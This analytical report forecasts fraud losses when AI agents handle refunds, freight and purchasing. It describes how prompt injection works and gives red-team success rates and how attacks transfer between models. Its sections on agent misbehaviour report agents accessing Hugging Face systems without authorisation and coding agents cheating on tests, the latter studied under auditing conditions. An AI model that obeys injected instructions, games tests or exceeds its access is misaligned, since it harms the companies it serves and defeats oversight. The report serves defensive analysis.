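| Approving refunds | A customer's fifth broken item this month | The price of the item, many times over |
| Paying invoices | New bank details for a familiar supplier | One or more large payments |
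| Opening accounts | Several businesses at one home address | An account to use in other frauds |
| Releasing goods | The wrong truck for the booking | The goods |

The cost of a mistake varies greatly across these jobs. A refund agent may lose $60 at a time, while a single decision by a booking agent could have lost the $2.6 million load of cigarettes in the Manhattan indictment.

Freight brokers began handing over some of this work in 2026. In October C.H. Robinson, a large American broker, launched agents for international freight that cut quoting time from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026). The company credits AI for part of its growing profitability (Ohlemeier, 2026, *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026*), so its competitors have a reason to follow. Unlike an agent that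 only writes quotes, one that picks the carrier can give a load to a thief. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* that the first commercial agents for finding carriers were also announced in 2026.

Smaller brokers may all end up with similar agents. The head of Freight Hero, an AI vendor, says in PYMNTS's *Freight Brokers Want AI That Shows Up Already Working* (2026) that brokers want the finished result and don't want to configure AI themselves. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, many brokers will run one vendor's standard settings, and a trick that works on one broker's agent will probably work on the rest.

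In online shopping, *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) reports that large companies are already deploying agents, and that demonstration systems can create orders, negotiate and coordinate payments. Agents can also act for both sides of a sale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment called *Project Deal* (2026) in which agents traded goods for its staff, and one offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

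Announcements like these don't show how many decisions agents make alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents, but such organisations may still have a person approve every payment. A forecast should measure exposure by the number of transactions agents complete without anyone's approval.

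### How an agent differs from a clerk

Prompt injection uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. It works because the model receives the company's rules, the customer's request and any documents as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. In direct injection, the attacker talks to the agent as a customer would. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in an email, file or web page that the agent will read while working for somebody else. A human clerk can fall for a forged message from a manager, but is unlikely to obey an instruction in a supplier's brochure.

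A thief who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. Copies of an agent have the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will often fool them all. Attempts also carry very little risk. A false refund claim typed at home usually leads only to a refusal, whereas presenting forged papers at a warehouse risks arrest each time.

Agents also have advantages over clerks. An agent can read the last claim of the night as carefully as the first. It can log every message and step, and a gang can't bribe or intimidate it.

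These advantages have limits. A log is useful only if investigators can trust it. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* warns that a company may label a transaction fraudulent without a verifiable link to the evidence. A gang can still bribe whoever writes the agent's instructions, as it might bribe the staff who dispatch driverless trucks. A bribe may be unnecessary, since some agents have given things away to people who simply asked.

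### How often attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition in which 464 people tried to attack agents built on 13 models. The attackers planted text in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final answer, so the user would not notice. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

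The attackers had the unusual advantage of seeing the whole conversation and knowing exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. But a thief who can keep trying doesn't need a high rate. If every attempt had the same independent chance, he would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 8 attempts against the weakest model and 139 against the strongest. In practice some tasks were much harder than others, and every attack on Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 24 of its 37 scenarios.

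Successful attacks often worked on other developers' models too. When the researchers reused the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model. One template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. So a thief who finds one good attack may be able to use it on several companies, even if they buy their models from different suppliers.

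Newer models seem harder to fool. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed against 16% of a set of saved attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People had written some of these attacks against the older model, which may explain part of the gap. AI companies have since released newer models, so all these percentages are already somewhat out of date.

Attacks succeeded more often in an earlier competition, held in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 tries. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The later competition used different scenarios and usually required concealment as well, so its lower rates don't necessarily show a year's progress.

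*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested something closer to a refund desk. Zhang wrote 100 messages in which customers of ten kinds of service tried to get concessions they weren't entitled to, and sent them to five models. The attempts succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, 28% at a hotel front desk, 13% to 17% on a shopping hotline and in two similar services, and 2% to 6% in the safest services, which included a healthcare portal. With so few messages per service, the ranking could easily change. Other language models scored the attempts, based only on the agent's first reply. No money could move, so the success rates don't measure losses, since a payment system might block a refund that an agent had promised.

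Customers who know a company's rules may have more success manipulating its AI agents than those who rely on standard tricks. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) describes an automated attacker that used a company's refund and cancellation policy to argue its case. This worked better than emotional appeals and other well-known methods. Dishonest customers have always used company policy against clerks, but software can now prepare the argument for each of them.

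Tests are easier to count than real thefts. If a thief takes over a carrier's email account and an AI agent then books the load, the police and CargoNet will probably record the theft as an ordinary fictitious pickup. Fraud against agents could be measured only if people who report thefts stated whether a person or an agent made the booking.

### Agents that run shops

Some agents have lost real goods. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

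Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of an AI-run shop, with newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers who could no longer get a discount may have asked for something else, a form of displacement. The manager refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this to the manager and the shopkeeper running on the same underlying model and having the same blind spots.

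Claudius also responded poorly to theft and deception. When an employee reported shoplifting, it proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to ask for payment, then tried to hire the employee as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. Anthropic then gave reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* their own Claudius, and they also found ways to get free goods.

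Fixed procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and gave it a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic made several changes over the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The later results also looked better because employees got bored and tried to trick Claudius less often, whereas thieves who were making money would have less reason to stop.

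Andon Labs later put another agent, Luna, in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours and could watch through security cameras, but it hired people to work there. Andon Labs told blooloop, a trade news site, that the reasons included "painting the walls and preventing theft". Fortune (2026) reports that the company also runs cafés in which agents make the decisions and people do the physical work. Unlike self-checkout stores, these businesses have automated the manager's job and kept the staff whose presence deters shoplifters.

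### Simulated markets

Researchers at Microsoft built a simulated market in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants and building contractors. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), they let some sellers cheat with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. The older OpenAI model GPT-4o and two small models often sent every payment to a seller that used prompt injection.

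Dishonest sellers might not need these tricks. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, and the models seldom accepted third offers, even when they were just as good. A criminal who has bought a carrier could therefore use software to answer every request within a second and win loads from honest carriers that take time to check whether they have a truck free.

Ezaki and colleagues simulated freight markets in which 50 agents acting for shippers chose among 20 carriers each day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76% of the agents asked for the same carrier without having communicated. The choice may have been sensible, since the favourite in one market combined a low price with high reliability. But criminals could also use this pattern to decide what kind of carrier to buy or impersonate.

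In the same simulation, the favourite carrier's price rose and agents began trying cheap new carriers with no ratings. This helps honest newcomers, but it also helps thieves who have just registered a company. The simulated carriers never stole anything, so the study doesn't measure how many loads would be stolen. Using models from three different suppliers did not clearly spread the agents' choices across more carriers, but showing how much capacity each carrier had left reduced the concentration by a third.

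### When the agent breaks the rules

Criminologists have also begun to study agents as possible offenders. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) uses an existing division into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI, and argues that criminologists need separate theories for agents that interact with each other. Most of the losses discussed here come from crimes against AI, but an agent can also cause harm without a criminal directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to improve their scores in a test.

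Two experiments have tested whether agents behave better when told about a human auditor. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents programming tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. Across 600 attempts, a note that an auditor would review every file change reduced the odds of cheating by about 40%, but after correction for multiple tests this could be chance. The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of attempts without the note and 75% with it, two Chinese models hardly changed, and two Claude models never cheated. A sentence stating that the instructions took priority over the test worked much better, and no agent cheated in the 280 attempts that included it.

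In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put agents into 420 teams and forbade them to discuss their tasks. Among agents told that an auditor read the team's chat, 6.3% broke this rule, compared with 3.2% of the others. Most of the forbidden messages pointed out a faulty test, so the agents may have been trying to report it to the auditor. Either way, forecasters shouldn't assume that a warning about an auditor will restrain agents as reliably as a bystander deterred burglars in virtual reality.

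### A refund agent with a million claims

Suppose an agent handles a million refund claims a year, averaging $60 each, and costs $4 less per claim than a clerk. The company saves $4 million a year, but about 66,700 extra false refunds, or one for every 15 claims, would cancel that saving.

An ordinary rise in the error rate is unlikely to erase the saving. Suppose 20,000 of the million claims are false and clerks approve half of them, at a cost of $600,000 a year. An agent that approved all 20,000 would add only another $600,000. The saving disappears only if people make many more false claims, which is a real danger when attempts take little effort and the same trick works on the agent every time.

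Suppose a gang finds wording that works half the time. This is plausible because, in the 2026 competition results, attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. The gang would need to submit about 133,000 claims to get 66,700 refunds. Software submitting one claim a second could do this in 37 hours. Clerks who spent five minutes on each claim would need 11,000 working hours, and at least one of them would surely notice the scheme.

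Halving the agent's error rate would lengthen the attack only from 37 hours to about three days. A daily limit on automatic refunds would slow the gang far more. If automatic refunds stopped at 20% above the usual 2,740 or so claims a day, the gang could take roughly 550 extra refunds, worth $33,000, each day and would need four months to cancel the year's saving.

A limit per customer is weaker, because accounts are cheap to open. If each account can have three refunds, the gang needs 22,200 accounts, but each one brings in $180. Counting refunds by delivery address or verified payment card works better, because these are harder to copy. All these limits will also delay refunds for some honest customers, for example after Christmas. The wages of the people who clear the queue of delayed refunds count as replacement protection in the net-saving formula.

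The $60 average may be too low for false claims, since someone who invents a broken item can invent an expensive one. At $200 each, 20,000 extra false refunds would be enough. Capping the size of automatic refunds would address this more easily than improving the model.

### Rules and agents as guardians

Payment software, not the model, should enforce a daily limit, because a customer may talk the model out of it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tests this approach on a shop's rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A persistent customer got the agent to send the money elsewhere when the rule appeared only in its written instructions. When software checked the rule before each payment, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. The check works without having to identify dishonest customers, but it doesn't stop someone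 from falsely claiming that a kettle is broken and getting a refund to the original card.

A second agent could also act as a guardian by reading every approval the first one makes, which no human supervisor has time to do. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each falls for 5% of attacks. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.25% of attacks would get past both. If the second fell for half of the attacks that fool the first, 2.5% would get through, ten times as many.

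The competition results suggest that a company using a cheap model for routine work should have a more robust model check it, rather than the other way round. A typical model would have been a poor check on Claude Opus 4.5, because about half or more of the attacks that beat Opus also worked on the typical model. But none of the saved attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Thieves who learn of the arrangement will try to write attacks that beat both models.

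### Three forecasts

Earlier automation suggests three ways losses from agents could develop. The table applies each to the refund desk above, where false refunds cost $600,000 a year when clerks ran it.

| Forecast | Earlier case | Change in that case | Refund losses | What remains of the $4 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses rise and then level off | Self-checkout | 22% higher in the first year | $732,000 | $3.87 million |
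| Fewer but larger losses | Freight fraud | 39% higher, with 25% fewer incidents | $834,000 | $3.77 million |
| Machines protect better than people | Car immobilisers | 78% lower | $132,000 | $4.47 million |

These percentages come from other industries, and the freight figures cover all cargo theft, most of it from companies where people made the decisions. Losses would have to reach $4.6 million, nearly eight times the starting level, to cancel the saving, and none of the three percentages brings them close to that. For small refunds, an estimator will therefore learn more by working out how many times one successful trick could be repeated than by choosing between 22% and 39%.

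Losses from AI agents that handle refunds and online shopping will probably follow the same pattern as losses from self-checkout, rising until somebody finds it worthwhile to control them and then levelling off. The losses are small and frequent, honest mistakes look much like fraud, and the company that runs the agent usually pays for its errors. But false refunds are harder to detect than missing stock, which a shop can count, and a company may never find out that it paid one. To measure its losses, it would have to investigate a random sample of approved claims. If a marketplace runs the agent but its sellers pay for the refunds, losses may never level off.

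Freight booking and invoice payment fit the second forecast better. One decision can release something very valuable, the two sides seldom meet, and professional criminals already work in the field. Agents that stop clumsy frauds would reduce the number of incidents but leave the gangs that are able to buy a carrier or take over an email account. Losing one $2.6 million load costs as much as 43,000 false refunds, so a broker should set aside money for rare large losses even if its agents make fewer mistakes than its clerks did. Brokers that use the same vendor could also suffer such losses in the same week.

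The immobiliser forecast will hold only if protection is standard, hard to undo and outside the model's control. Releasing goods may be the task best suited to such protection, because software can require a second approval for every change of carrier or destination. Companies will add these checks sooner if they bear the losses or if the law requires the checks, as Canadian law requires immobilisers in new cars. Few thefts at first would be weak evidence that the checks work, because an agent could have a weakness that few thieves know about yet, as some Hyundai and Kia cars did for years.

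The organisations closest to the subject have published expectations about risk rather than estimates of losses in dollars, and most of them have a commercial interest in it. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even a low success rate matters when agents read thousands of outside messages a day, and they want defences built around the model as well as into it. That warning benefits Gray Swan AI, the security company that ran the competition, but several co-authors work for companies that sell the models. Anthropic, which sells Claude, expects agents to be able to run businesses soon but says a wide gap remains between "capable" and "completely robust". *Magentic Marketplace* recommends that people keep control of high-stakes purchases, although Microsoft sells agents too. In freight, C.H. Robinson's chief executive argues that AI needs human expertise, which his company also sells (Bozeman,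 2026, *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*). The warnings from Anthropic and Microsoft deserve the most weight, because they could drive away those companies' customers.
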